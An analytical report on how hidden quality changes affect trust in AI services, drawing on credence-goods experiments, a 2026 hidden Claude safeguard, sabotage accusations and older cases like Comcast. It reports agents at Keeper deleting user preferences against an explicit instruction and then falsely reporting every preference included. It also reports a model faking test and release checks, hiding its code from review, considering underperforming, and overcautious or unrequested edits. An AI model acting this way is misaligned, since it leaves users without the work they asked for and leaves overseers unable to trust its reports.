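Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested the theory with 936 students, who played buyers and sellers for real money over 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer had a minor or a serious problem with equal probability, and only the seller learned which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and solved only minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 points and solved either kind. A solved problem was worth 10 points to the buyer, and people who did not trade received 1.6 points each.

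Without any protection, a selfish seller always provides the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. That treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 points to the buyer on average. The buyer gets 1.6 points for staying out, and prices are whole numbers, so the buyer should pay at most 3. The seller would then make a profit of 1 point, less than the 1.6 for not trading, so nobody should trade.

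The table shows what happened when buyers met sellers at random and could not identify them. Undertreatment is the share of serious problems that received the cheap treatment, and efficiency is the share of possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved.

| Protection | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Efficiency | Buyer's average points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 53% | 18% | 1.00 |
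| Verifiability only | 50% | 60% | 16% | 1.06 |
| Liability only | 82% | ruled out | 84% | 2.12 |
| Both | 82% | ruled out | 81% | 2.37 |

Liability worked as the theory predicted, but verifiability made almost no difference. In theory, verifiability is enough to prevent cheating because sellers can set prices that earn them the same profit on either treatment. For example, if they charge 6 for the cheap treatment and 10 for the expensive one, they earn 4 points either way. Sellers chose such prices only about 4% of the time. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which earned them 4 points for the cheap treatment and 2 for the expensive one.

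Attestation, which proves which model answered, would stop a provider from lying about the model but would not solve the problem by itself. The provider would still earn more by using a cheaper model whenever its terms allowed. This incentive is stronger under a flat subscription, because the user pays the same however much an answer costs to produce.

The experiment also shows distrust spreading from sellers who undertreat buyers to other sellers. In the two markets without liability, buyers traded 57% of the time after a round in which they had received good enough treatment, and 32% after a seller had undertreated them. They could not identify sellers, and the next seller was a different person three times out of four. With no protection at all, 27% of sellers were honest and provided the right treatment in every round, but they lost business because of what others had done.

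The buyers in this experiment could tell from their points when a treatment had failed. Most chatbot users get no such feedback, so their distrust is more likely to come from a news story, a forum or the provider's own admission.

AI systems can also act as sellers. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), language models played the expert sellers in simulated credence-goods markets. Buyers without protection could expect to lose money, whether the researchers told the model to be selfish, to care about fairness or to maximise everyone's gains, or gave it no goal. Each sale was a one-off, so the models did not risk losing future customers.

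### How people read the next bad answer

Distrust can also grow within a single user's dealings with one service. Suppose a normal service gives a bad answer 10% of the time and a degraded one 30% of the time. Each bad answer then triples the odds that the service is degraded. After one bad answer, someone who had put the chance of degradation at 2% (odds of 2 to 98) would raise it to about 6% (6 to 98). Someone who started at 30% (30 to 70), perhaps after reading that Anthropic had secretly weakened some of Claude Fable 5's answers, would raise it to about 56% (90 to 70).

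| Bad answers in a row | User who started at 2% | User who started at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 56% |
| 2 | 16% | 79% |
| 3 | 36% | 92% |

Both users reasonably apply the same rule to the same bad answer, but one concludes that it is an ordinary mistake and the other that it was probably degraded. If they argued about it on a forum, neither could settle the matter by pointing to the answer.

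The disagreement can lead them to act differently. Suppose a right answer saves ten minutes and a wrong one that the user relies on loses 40. The service is then worth using as long as fewer than one answer in five is wrong. The user at 6% expects about 11% of answers to be wrong and gains more than four minutes per answer on average. The user at 56% expects about 21% to be wrong and would lose a little over half a minute per answer, so it makes sense for that user to stop. If the service was normal all along, stopping gives up an average of five minutes per answer. This is a small example of trust collapse, and one bad answer was enough to cause it because most of the user's suspicion came from the admission.

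The weak point of this example is the jump from 2% to 30%. If a provider admits to weakening answers on one subject, people who ask about something else have little reason to raise their estimate that much. But users who don't know how the provider chose that subject can't easily tell which others might be affected. A precise admission should therefore do less damage than a vague one, if users believe it.

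### Why trust is slow to return

A good answer is weaker evidence of normal service than a bad answer is of degraded service. If a normal service gives good answers 90% of the time and a degraded one 70%, each good answer multiplies the odds of degradation by 7/9, while each bad answer triples them. It therefore takes five good answers to outweigh one bad one. A user who starts out believing there is a 30% chance of degradation, and who judges every answer correctly, needs an average of about 26 answers from a normal service to get back to 2%.

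Trust recovers much more slowly when fluent text hides bad answers. If a user recognises only one bad answer in ten, whichever kind of service it comes from, they will notice a bad answer 1% of the time with a normal service and 3% of the time with a degraded one. A recognised bad answer still triples the odds that the service is degraded, but a good-looking answer hardly lowers them, because a degraded service produces nearly as many. It now takes 54 good-looking answers to outweigh one recognised mistake. If the user suspects changes that leave no visible trace, no number of good-looking answers will reduce that suspicion.

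A user who leaves a service out of distrust also stops seeing evidence that could show the distrust was mistaken. By contrast, someone who trusts a bad service too much keeps using it and encountering its errors.

Reliable labels can restore trust much faster than a run of good answers. If a user thinks that 30% of answers come from a degraded version, and the provider labels nine in ten of those, the chance that an unlabelled answer is degraded drops to about 4% (0.03 out of 0.73). If the provider labels only half of them, the chance is still about 18%. Labels give users the information that buyers in Akerlof's market lacked, so they can trust the good answers fully and the rest less. But a provider that promised to announce every switch and then failed to do so would damage confidence in all its unlabelled answers.

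### When reputation keeps a provider honest

Akerlof expected markets to develop defences, such as guarantees and brand names. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when this threat is enough to keep a seller honest. They assumed that buyers discover a product's quality by using it and tell one another at once, so a seller that cheats loses all its customers in the next period. Even then, the seller stays honest only if the future profits it would lose are worth more than the immediate gain from cheating, so it must charge enough above its costs to earn those profits.

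The services in the earlier example allow a rough calculation. Let m be the monthly profit on each user of the full service, r the monthly interest rate, and d the chance each month that users discover the degradation and leave. Degrading the service adds $9 a month until that happens. If the number of users otherwise stays the same, honesty pays when

m/r ≥ (m + 9)/(r + d), which simplifies to m ≥ 9r/d

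At an interest rate of 1% a month, a provider that is certain to be found out within the month needs a profit of only 9 cents per user to stay honest. If the monthly chance of discovery is 10%, it needs 90 cents. If the chance is 1%, it needs $9, which would require a price of $23. Users will pay no more than $20, which limits an honest provider's profit to $6, so concern for its reputation won't keep the provider honest if the monthly chance of discovery is below 1.5%.

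That limit assumes that everyone leaves after a discovery. If only one user in ten leaves, the monthly chance of discovery has to be ten times as high, or 15%. Klein and Leffler similarly note that a seller needs a larger profit margin to stay honest if buyers communicate poorly, forget, or are continually replaced by newcomers who haven't heard.

Reputation is a fairly good check on large AI providers when a change is big and affects everyone, because millions of people use the same few services, researchers test them, and employees may talk. A change that affects one request in a thousand, or only certain accounts, could easily go unnoticed. Reputation is therefore least reliable for the changes that outside tests also tend to miss.

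Competition doesn't necessarily help. Klein and Leffler show that if competition drives the price of a high-quality product down to its cost, the seller has no future profit to protect and will cheat. When Dulleck and colleagues let buyers with no other protection choose among several sellers in laboratory markets, the share who traded rose from 45% to 73% and prices fell, but undertreatment did not fall. When buyers could also recognise sellers they had dealt with before, 85% traded, yet efficiency was only 14%.

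The combination worked better when buyers could also verify which treatment they had received. Undertreatment then fell from 60% to 36% and efficiency rose from 16% to 46%, though markets with liability did far better. This is the most encouraging result for attestation, because large AI providers already compete under their own names.

The experiment may understate the effect of reputation. Sellers knew that the game would end after 16 rounds, and buyers learned nothing about how a seller had treated anyone else, whereas AI users constantly share their experiences. However, Dulleck and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a simpler market in which it made no difference whether buyers could see a seller's whole history or only their own dealings with that seller.

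Reputation also depends on buyers knowing whom to blame. Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers can't identify the producer, a bad product costs every firm in the industry some of its future sales. Someone who uses a chatbot inside a bank's app may not know which company's model is behind it, so a bad answer may lead them to distrust AI in general.

### Whether AI users have turned away

Erlei, Cau and colleagues tested Akerlof's problem with AI systems in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026). Participants worked on three tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. The researchers varied how many of the systems were poor and how much participants knew about the systems.

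Participants who knew nothing about the individual systems used AI less when more of the systems were poor, but they didn't adjust enough. They used AI too little when few systems were poor and too much when many were, handing over decisions they would have done better to make themselves. They learned only slightly from one round to the next. Akerlof's buyers would have left a market with many poor systems, but many of these participants kept using AI and did worse as a result.

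Telling participants how accurate each system was, but not how well it would cope with unfamiliar cases, helped them avoid the poor ones. This helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, though the benefit shrank when most systems were poor. The partial information did not change how often people used AI. Even participants with full information, who avoided the poor systems, handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Their results were about 20% worse than if they had handed over every decision. Some reluctance to use AI therefore has nothing to do with hidden quality, and better disclosure won't remove it.

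These findings make usage figures hard to interpret, because people can keep using a service they distrust if they check its work. In the example with the ten-minute saving, suppose a check takes five minutes and catches every error. A user who puts the chance of degradation at 56% would lose time by relying on unchecked answers but save nearly three minutes on each by checking. In the provider's statistics, that user would look the same as one who trusts the service completely. The only difference would be that the suspicious user stops asking questions whose answers nobody can check quickly.

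*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) cites consumer reports in which between 62% and 74% of younger American adults used generative AI to manage their finances. Many people were evidently willing to take advice that they would struggle to judge. The reports date from 2024, before the main cases of hidden change, so they provide a baseline for measuring a loss of trust but can't show whether one has happened since. They also come from Cleo and Experian, which both sell financial services.

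The public record of 2025 and 2026 shows plenty of anger but no clear sign of a general collapse in trust. The ChatGPT subscriber who tried several accounts to get the Pro model kept paying, and users who complained about GPT-6.2 limits wanted more of the service. These examples overrepresent committed users, because people who quietly left had no reason to post about limits. A better test would compare what people asked before and after a provider admitted to a hidden change. If trust had collapsed, questions about medicine, law and money should have dropped sharply, while requests for code and rewritten emails stayed steady.

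## The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5 and the later sabotage claims

In June 2026 Anthropic admitted to a hidden limit on one narrow subject, the development of the most advanced language models. The limit is well documented because Anthropic described it in its system card two days before withdrawing it. By the end of November, people were accusing Anthropic's models of sabotaging a pixel-art generator and a matchmaking service. These accusations rest on the accusers' accounts, and the most detailed one looks more like misplaced caution than sabotage.

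### The safeguard announced on 9 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. The system card also described a limit on help with "frontier LLM development", giving as examples pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of machine learning chips. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026) quoted the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, published the day after the release.

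When a request touched on cybersecurity or biology, Fable 5 handed it to a weaker model and the user could see the switch. On frontier development, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. The company named three possible means:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding an instruction to keep the advice general.
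- A steering vector alters the model's internal activations while it writes.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, which a provider can switch on for some requests and leave off for others.

A "Fable 5" label would have been accurate in all three cases. Anthropic introduced the list with "such as", so it is unclear which of these it used. It also did not describe in the passage how much worse the answers would be.

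Some reports mistakenly described the hidden limit as a defence against distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). In the passage Willison quoted, Anthropic listed distillation attempts among the subjects whose safeguards users could see.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The limit could therefore have affected a large share of a few customers' requests. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and each sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would have affected 30% of their requests. If each sent ten times the average, the share would have been 3%. An outside auditor sampling requests at random would have needed about 10,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request.

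Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Anthropic feared that Claude would speed up other developers building equally dangerous systems, possibly with weaker safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It also noted that its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models. A heading elsewhere in the card refers to the original measures as "competitive use safeguards", which suggests that commercial and safety reasons were hard to separate even inside the company.

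### Two days to the reversal

In his post of 10 June, Willison credited the blogger Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage. Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. He found the talk of models accelerating their own development rather like science fiction, and objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. He later added that Anthropic had backed down after widespread outrage among researchers.

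The card's list of changes dates the new policy to 11 June. Flagged requests about frontier development would now fall back to a Claude Opus model, as flagged cybersecurity requests already did. Anthropic replaced the description of the hidden safeguards and deleted a footnote about the alignment of models with them. It kept a discussion of whether the original safeguards raised concerns about the model's welfare, and marked it as referring to the earlier version.

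Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June, after a US government export-control directive. The suspension was separate from the hidden limit, but it meant that the public had used Fable 5 for only about three days, at most about two of them under the limit. Few people can have received a weakened answer in that time, far fewer than the announcement reached.

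### Whether a safeguard can work better hidden

Anthropic argued that hidden safeguards can be narrower than visible ones and are harder to probe. The reasoning is sound but limited. Someone who wants to get past a visible safeguard can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. To prevent this, a provider has to block a wide range of similar requests, many of them innocent. If the safeguard is hidden, the person can't easily tell which wording got through, so the provider can block fewer requests.

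A hidden limit works best against people who have few ways to test what they receive. A company that trains large models can run the code Claude writes, measure how fast a model learns with it, and compare the result with code from a rival system. The limit was aimed at such companies, and the system card had told them what to look for. A student or small research group is much less likely to notice.

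A hidden limit also makes it harder for wrongly flagged users to object. Suppose the classifier correctly flags two requests in 10,000 and wrongly flags one. The total would match Anthropic's estimate of 0.03%, but a third of the people affected would have done nothing wrong. If the fallback were visible, they would know to rephrase the question, complain or use another model, but when the limit is hidden they get a poor answer and probably blame themselves or the problem.

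In research, that can lead to false conclusions. For example, a doctoral student might ask Claude to implement a new way of dividing training among machines and receive weakened code that runs, but slowly. The student reports that the method doesn't work, and other researchers drop it. A refusal would have delayed the student by an afternoon, but the weakened code has put a false result into the literature, and the student has no reason to check it.

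Anthropic later called its choice the wrong tradeoff. The company deserved some credit for announcing the limit, since outsiders might have taken a long time to find it. A provider that expects the same reaction might say nothing next time, which would be worse.

### What visible fallbacks did to benchmarks

Visible fallbacks also caused problems for organisations that test models. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, several reported that they couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some questions or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. Through the API, testers received a refusal for a flagged request unless they had turned on the optional fallback.

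Testers therefore had to decide what a score for Fable 5 should measure. On about 8% of the tasks in the main index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8. Most of these tasks were science questions, and the company included Opus 4.8's answers in Fable 5's score. Fable 5 came first with 64.9, 3.5% above Opus 4.8. That margin probably understates the difference between the two models, because Opus 4.8 supplied some of Fable 5's answers.

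Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted each refusal as a failure. Fable 5's scores on the overall index were nearly the same, at 75.14% and 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it ranked second with 93.18% when fallback answers were included and 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. If both scores come from the same run, the gap of about 38 points consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right, which means Opus 4.8 supplied about two fifths of the correct answers that appeared under Fable 5's name.

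Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, shows that the safeguards also affected work outside the subjects they were meant to cover. Its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, with ordinary science questions flagged as "cybersecurity or biology". Sometimes Opus 4.8 took over in the middle of a task. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The composite score was 22.0%, below the 24.0% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A 35% share of diverted tasks would give a composite of about 21%, so the evaluators may have used slightly different sets of tasks for each figure.

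Anthropic had knowingly accepted some false alarms. It wrote that it had put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and would make the classifiers more precise later. It seems to have done so. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1.

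Because the testers could see the fallbacks, they could count them, publish two scores and let readers choose. If Anthropic had kept the original safeguard, a benchmark on training language models would have produced a single low score, with no log entry of the interference. ARC Prize, which runs a set of reasoning tests, held back for a different reason. Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and ARC Prize did not want to hand over its private questions.

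### The limits trained into Fable 5.2

Anthropic described another approach in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the relevant passage. During training, the company had taken steps to limit the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development. In areas such as improving language-model architecture and optimising kernels (the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips), Fable 5.2 performed at about the level of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic wrote that it had made sure the changes didn't affect programming, hardware development or traditional machine-learning research, and that it did not alter these capabilities while serving the model. A small set of topics, including kernels for certain unusual chips, triggered a visible fallback to Opus 5.

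This limit differs from the one in June in ways that matter to users. It is in the weights, so it applies to everyone who uses the model, and no classifier selects which requests get worse answers. Anthropic announced it at launch and gave a level of performance that outsiders can check by running Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 on the same kernels. Users who haven't read the launch post may still be disappointed, but their answers won't be secretly weakened from one day to the next.

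Breunig notes that Fable 5.2 scores below GLM-5.3, a rival model, on a public benchmark of AI development. That low score fits the limit Anthropic announced and doesn't point to a second, hidden one. A much higher score for Opus 5.5 on the same test would count against Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 were about equal.

The promise that nothing else was affected is harder to check. Training that weakens one skill can also weaken related ones, and the line between language model architecture and ordinary machine learning isn't obvious. A programmer building a small image model uses many of the same techniques as a laboratory building a large language model. Anthropic has presumably tested for such side effects, but the assurance comes from the company itself.

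### The accusations of late November

In the days before Thanksgiving (26 November), developers began posting that Claude was sabotaging their machine-learning work. Breunig links to such posts by the developer Pietro Schirano, a pixel artist known as Astropulse, and Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper. When Breunig wrote on 27 November, he had found only screenshots and hearsay. Nobody had released a full session record or an experiment that others could repeat.

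Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) sets out the last two claims in detail, as the claimants told them. Astropulse, who makes image models that draw pixel art, posted pictures from two models in training. One, built with Claude's help, was still producing broken figures after 24,000 training steps, while the other, built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon, drew clean ones after 4,000. He accused Claude of building something other than what it had described, ignoring explicit instructions, slowing the training and withholding high-resolution examples. The automatic tests had passed, and everything had looked fine to him.

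The pictures show that one model turned out much better than the other, but not why. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, such as a badly chosen learning rate. If Astropulse built the Gemini version second, he may also have given better instructions after the first failure. He reported none of these problems with an earlier, smaller model, which could mean that something had changed in Claude or the larger model was harder to build. He ran the comparison after reading other people's accusations.

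If the two assistants were equally good, Gemini would still produce the better result in a single comparison half the time. If Astropulse repeated the exercise five times from the same written brief, Gemini would have only a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five. Five wins would therefore be hard to attribute to chance, but they wouldn't show intent, because Gemini might just be better at this kind of work.

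### Keeper's missing preferences

Kozloski's evidence is better, though it was weak at first. He asked Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged Keeper's code, and Neon reported that it had. A question worded that way encourages a yes. Neon also found that Claude had "intentionally sabotaged" a model for estimating members' IQ, but Freedom Bunker's account gives no details. Kozloski then published a timeline that one of his engineers had compiled from Claude's work logs, the company's messages and the history of the code. Neon wrote the summary, and Kozloski attached four redacted exhibits.

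According to this timeline, an engineer told Claude on 15 October to test every preference that members had expressed about looks, including skin tone. On 20 October Keeper's head of machine learning said to keep every preference unless it made the predictions less accurate, and Claude agreed. Claude had divided the job among several helper agents, copies of the model that each work on part of a task. An hour after Claude agreed, one of them labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside by default. Half an hour later, another also set aside skin tone.

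On 22 October Claude told the engineer that skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later, an agent reviewing the work concluded that a human should decide. The agent fixing the code deleted the preferences anyway, and Claude reported that it had fixed "two real problems". A shortened update for Keeper's managers mentioned ethnicity but no longer mentioned skin tone. On 19 November Claude drafted a message saying that every preference was included. Eleven minutes later it noted that one in seven members it had sampled had no usable preferences about looks.

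Keeper says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. In nearly a quarter of these cases, other wishes disappeared too. A member who had asked for "light skin and blue eyes" also lost the preference for blue eyes, because the code threw out the whole preference if any part mentioned skin. Keeper was ignoring what these members had asked for without telling them, and didn't know it was doing so.

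If the timeline is accurate, Claude disobeyed an instruction and gave its employer false reports. These are serious failures, and Kozloski has good reason to be angry. But the logs include a reason for the deletion, recorded before anyone accused Claude of anything: the agents were treating skin tone as a legally or morally protected characteristic. The same code also dropped preferences about features that Keeper's model didn't track, such as freckles, which nobody would suppress for ideological reasons. The full logs would show whether the agent that first shelved ethnicity ever received the instruction to keep everything, which may have been lost when the task passed from one agent to another.

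Neither of Anthropic's admitted limits explains this case. The company had withdrawn the June safeguard four months earlier. The model credited in the code was Opus 5.5, and the deletions happened in October, before Fable 5.2 came out. Matching people by their tastes also has little to do with frontier language models. The June admission may have made people more likely to suspect Anthropic, but it isn't evidence about what happened at Keeper.

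### Anthropic's denial

Anthropic had denied the accusations by 28 November. Levytam (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*, reports that the company pointed to its removal of the hidden research safeguards in June and attributed some of the recent complaints to overcaution. By this account, Claude can become too careful during a long task and withhold or change work that it should simply have done. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) notes that the complaints covered a range of uses besides AI research.

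Overcaution fits the Keeper case quite well. It fits Astropulse's case less well because there is no obvious reason for caution about a pixel-art generator, unless Claude was responding to possible copyright problems with the training pictures.

The denial is about how Anthropic trained Claude, and it could be true even if Claude behaved as the accusers mostly describe, because a model can pick up a habit that nobody intended, as GPT-4o did with flattery. In the June system card, Anthropic reported that a version of Mythos 5 with its harmlessness safeguards removed sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of biology tasks that could cause harm. The company judged the effect too small to change its conclusions, but the finding shows that a model may consider holding back even when its developer wants to see its full ability.

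The same card lists mistakes that Mythos 5 made in work for Anthropic. It reported that a software release was healthy without checking properly, and claimed to have tested some work end to end when it hadn't. Once it tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. Anthropic had no motive to train a model to mislead its own engineers, so these examples make it more likely that Keeper's false reports came from a general weakness in the models, though customers who rely on the models could still be misled.

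Citing the system card for the newer models, Kowalski (2026) reports in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. A user whose assistant gives up that often could easily suspect a hidden limit. But the figure comes from a particular set of tests and doesn't show how often the model gives up in ordinary use.

### Helpful edits that look like sabotage

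Breunig offers a simpler explanation for many of the complaints. Users get annoyed when an assistant keeps stopping to ask questions, so developers train models to make decisions on their own. The models base these decisions on the instructions, the code and what was usual in their training. They also produce more work than anyone can review. Users see a decision they like as initiative, but one they dislike and discover several days later looks like incompetence or sabotage.

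He had run into this himself while doing unusual experiments. A passing remark, or a question he wanted to save for later, would lead Claude to change several variables in the next run without telling him. He then had to find the changes and rerun the experiment. He largely fixed the problem by giving Claude written rules of scientific method, such as changing one thing at a time. He had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models, and he adds that the same thing happens with models deliberately modified to remove their refusals.

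If written instructions fix a fault and rival models share it, a secret Anthropic programme is an unlikely cause. But Breunig's evidence is also one person's experience. Claude changed his experiments because it gave his remarks too much weight, whereas at Keeper it went against a direct instruction. More precise instructions would help less with the problem at Keeper.

He also explains why the companies that build the models may not notice these problems. Their engineers influence what a model treats as normal, so their vague requests tend to produce what they wanted, while someone with an unusual project has to spell out far more. A rule in the code can also outlast the decision behind it. At Keeper, a different agent found the rule on 20 November during a new task and noted that "skin tone is protected".

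Several users had confronted Claude about the damage, but Breunig gives the replies little weight. He writes that asking a model why it did something can be useful, because the answer may point to a forgotten remark hundreds of lines earlier, which the user can then look up. An apology gives the user nothing to check. He suggests pretending to be angry after a model has done good work, because it will almost always apologise for that too.

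### What would settle the question

The competing explanations predict different things, so better evidence could separate them.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The limit announced for Fable 5.2 | Results no better than Opus 5.5's on kernels and model architecture, with normal results elsewhere |
| A secret limit on some requests | A drop on certain subjects or accounts that the same model doesn't show elsewhere |
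| Overcaution | A concern about fairness, privacy or harm that the logs record before the edit |
| Overeager editing | Unrequested changes in all kinds of work, some of them helpful, and from other companies' models too |
| Deliberate sabotage by the model | Steps that make the result worse for no other apparent reason, followed by a false report |

Full traces would help most with the cases already in dispute. A full trace records every instruction, every file the model read, every edit and every message between agents in a session. Keeper, a company with a grievance, selected the redacted exhibits, and a competitor's model summarised them. With the whole record, an outsider could check whether the helper agents knew of the instruction they broke, and whether Claude made other unrequested changes that Keeper was happy with. A trace still wouldn't show a steering vector or an altered prompt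 on Anthropic's side. Anthropic could check whether any safeguard had acted on those sessions, and an independent examiner with access to its logs could confirm the answer.

Replication is the better test of Astropulse's claim. He could publish his instructions, the data and both sets of code, so that other people could look for the missing high-resolution examples. They could then give the same brief to Claude and other models several times each, and should make it look like normal work. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

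To find a secret limit on machine-learning work in general, researchers would need a blind comparison with a control group. Claude may do worse than a rival on such work only because it is the weaker model at the moment, so they would also have to compare the two on unrelated programming tasks of similar difficulty. Reviewers should mark the results without knowing which model produced them. Suppose the rival succeeds at 75% of the machine-learning tasks and 80% of the others, while Claude succeeds at 60% and 80%. Claude's drop of 20 points is then 15 points larger than the rival's. The usual formula for comparing two success rates, extended to four, gives the number of runs needed in each group:

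n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.16 + 0.1875 + 0.16) / 0.15² ≈ 260

That makes just over 1,000 runs, which is affordable for short programming tasks but not for training a thousand image models. Researchers who found such a gap would then have to repeat the test on subjects Anthropic says it did not limit, because a gap in kernels and model architecture would only confirm what the company announced in November.

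## Earlier trust failures in other information systems

Customers of older information systems also argued with companies about faults and filters they couldn't see. The six cases in the table are better documented than the accusations against Claude, because courts, regulators or researchers eventually examined much of the evidence. They are not a fair sample, because they include only hidden changes that were discovered.

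| Case | Hidden from users | Signal they had | How it came out | Trust | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comcast, 2007–2008 | Forged messages that cut off file sharing | Uploads that failed | A customer recorded his own traffic | Complaints, but the customer base grew | An order that a court overturned, then a disclosure rule |
| Apple, 2017 | Slower processors in phones with worn batteries | A slow phone | Pooled benchmark scores | Anger, then recovery | Fines and settlements |
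| Facebook, 2014–2015 | Posts missing from the feed | Almost none | Published research | Hardly changed | Little until a European law of 2022 |
| Credit ratings, to 2008 | Weak loans behind top grades | Almost none before borrowers defaulted | Defaults and mass downgrades | Buyers fled the securities, but the agencies survived | A reform law in 2010 |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | A break-in and forged certificates | A warning in one browser | A user in Iran posted the warning | Gone within weeks | Public certificate logs |
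| Horizon, 1999–2019 | Software faults and remote changes to accounts | Shortfalls nobody could explain | A lawsuit brought out internal records | Managers and courts kept trusting it | Quashed convictions and compensation |

### Forged packets at Comcast

BitTorrent is a file-sharing system in which people download pieces of a file from one another's computers. In 2007, customers of Comcast, then the second-largest US broadband company, noticed that their BitTorrent uploads kept failing. Robert Topolski, a customer who understood network software, recorded the packets (small blocks of data) passing through his connection and found reset packets among them. A computer sends these to end a connection when something has gone badly wrong. They seemed to come from the computer at the other end of the connection, but Comcast's equipment had produced them.

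The Associated Press ran its own tests and reached the same conclusion. So did the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which compared records from both ends of a connection. One computer had received a reset that the other had never sent, so something in between must have forged it. Topolski could estimate where this happened because every packet carries a counter that drops by one at each router it passes. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2008), the American telecommunications regulator's ruling on the case, describes 18 interrupted tests. In each, the connection broke after the packet had passed four routers and was on its way out of Comcast's network.

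Comcast changed its story as the evidence accumulated. In August 2007 a spokesman denied that the company blocked any application or slowed any traffic. After the outside tests, Comcast admitted interfering with file sharing, but only when the network was congested. Topolski's records contradicted this too, showing that about 40% of his BitTorrent uploads failed at every hour and on every day of the week. In July 2008 the company conceded that it interfered regardless of congestion or the time of day.

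A chatbot's user can't run the test that settled this dispute. Two computers' records of what one sent the other should match, so a single extra packet proves interference. But a model can word a sound answer in many ways, and the user has no record from the other end. Attestation would supply part of the missing record by proving which model answered.

The Comcast case is closer to AI services in how people explained the failures. The FCC noted that customers who had trouble with only certain applications would tend to blame the applications instead of Comcast. *Statement of Chairman Kevin J. Martin* compared Comcast to a post office that opens a letter, decides not to deliver it and returns it stamped "address unknown". A researcher who gets weakened code from a chatbot may similarly conclude that the method was bad.

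Comcast had a real problem, since heavy users can slow a network for everyone. But the FCC found that its method affected people who used little capacity and did not affect heavy users of other software. The company could have slowed the heaviest users or charged them more. The FCC also rejected the argument that competition would keep broadband companies in check, because customers can't punish a practice they don't know about. It treated a company's willingness to tell customers about a practice as a sign that the practice is reasonable. Anthropic's hidden limit on Claude Fable 5 would have failed that test at the level of the individual answer.

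In August 2008 the FCC's commissioners voted three to two to make Comcast disclose its methods within 30 days and stop using them by the end of the year. They imposed no fine, partly because this was their first decision of the kind. Comcast sued, and in April 2010 the appeals court in Washington overturned the order in *Comcast Corporation v. FCC*, ruling that the FCC had not shown it had the legal power to issue it. That December the FCC adopted new rules, including a duty for companies to disclose how they manage their networks. In 2014 the same court struck down the rules' bans on blocking and discrimination but left the disclosure duty in place.

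Many customers complained, and more than 20,000 people wrote to the regulator, but Comcast still grew from about 13 million broadband customers at the end of 2007 to about 15 million a year later, according to its own accounts. Many households had only one or two companies to choose from, so this growth is weak evidence that people trusted Comcast.

### Pooled scores and Apple's batteries

The battery case began with complaints about slow iPhones from users of Geekbench, a program that gives a phone or computer a set of calculations and scores its speed. John Poole, founder of Geekbench's maker, Primate Labs, writes in *iPhone Performances and their Batteries* (2018) that the complaints came in September 2017, but he found no obvious cause and couldn't reproduce the problem. In December someone on Reddit advised people with slow iPhones to try a new battery.

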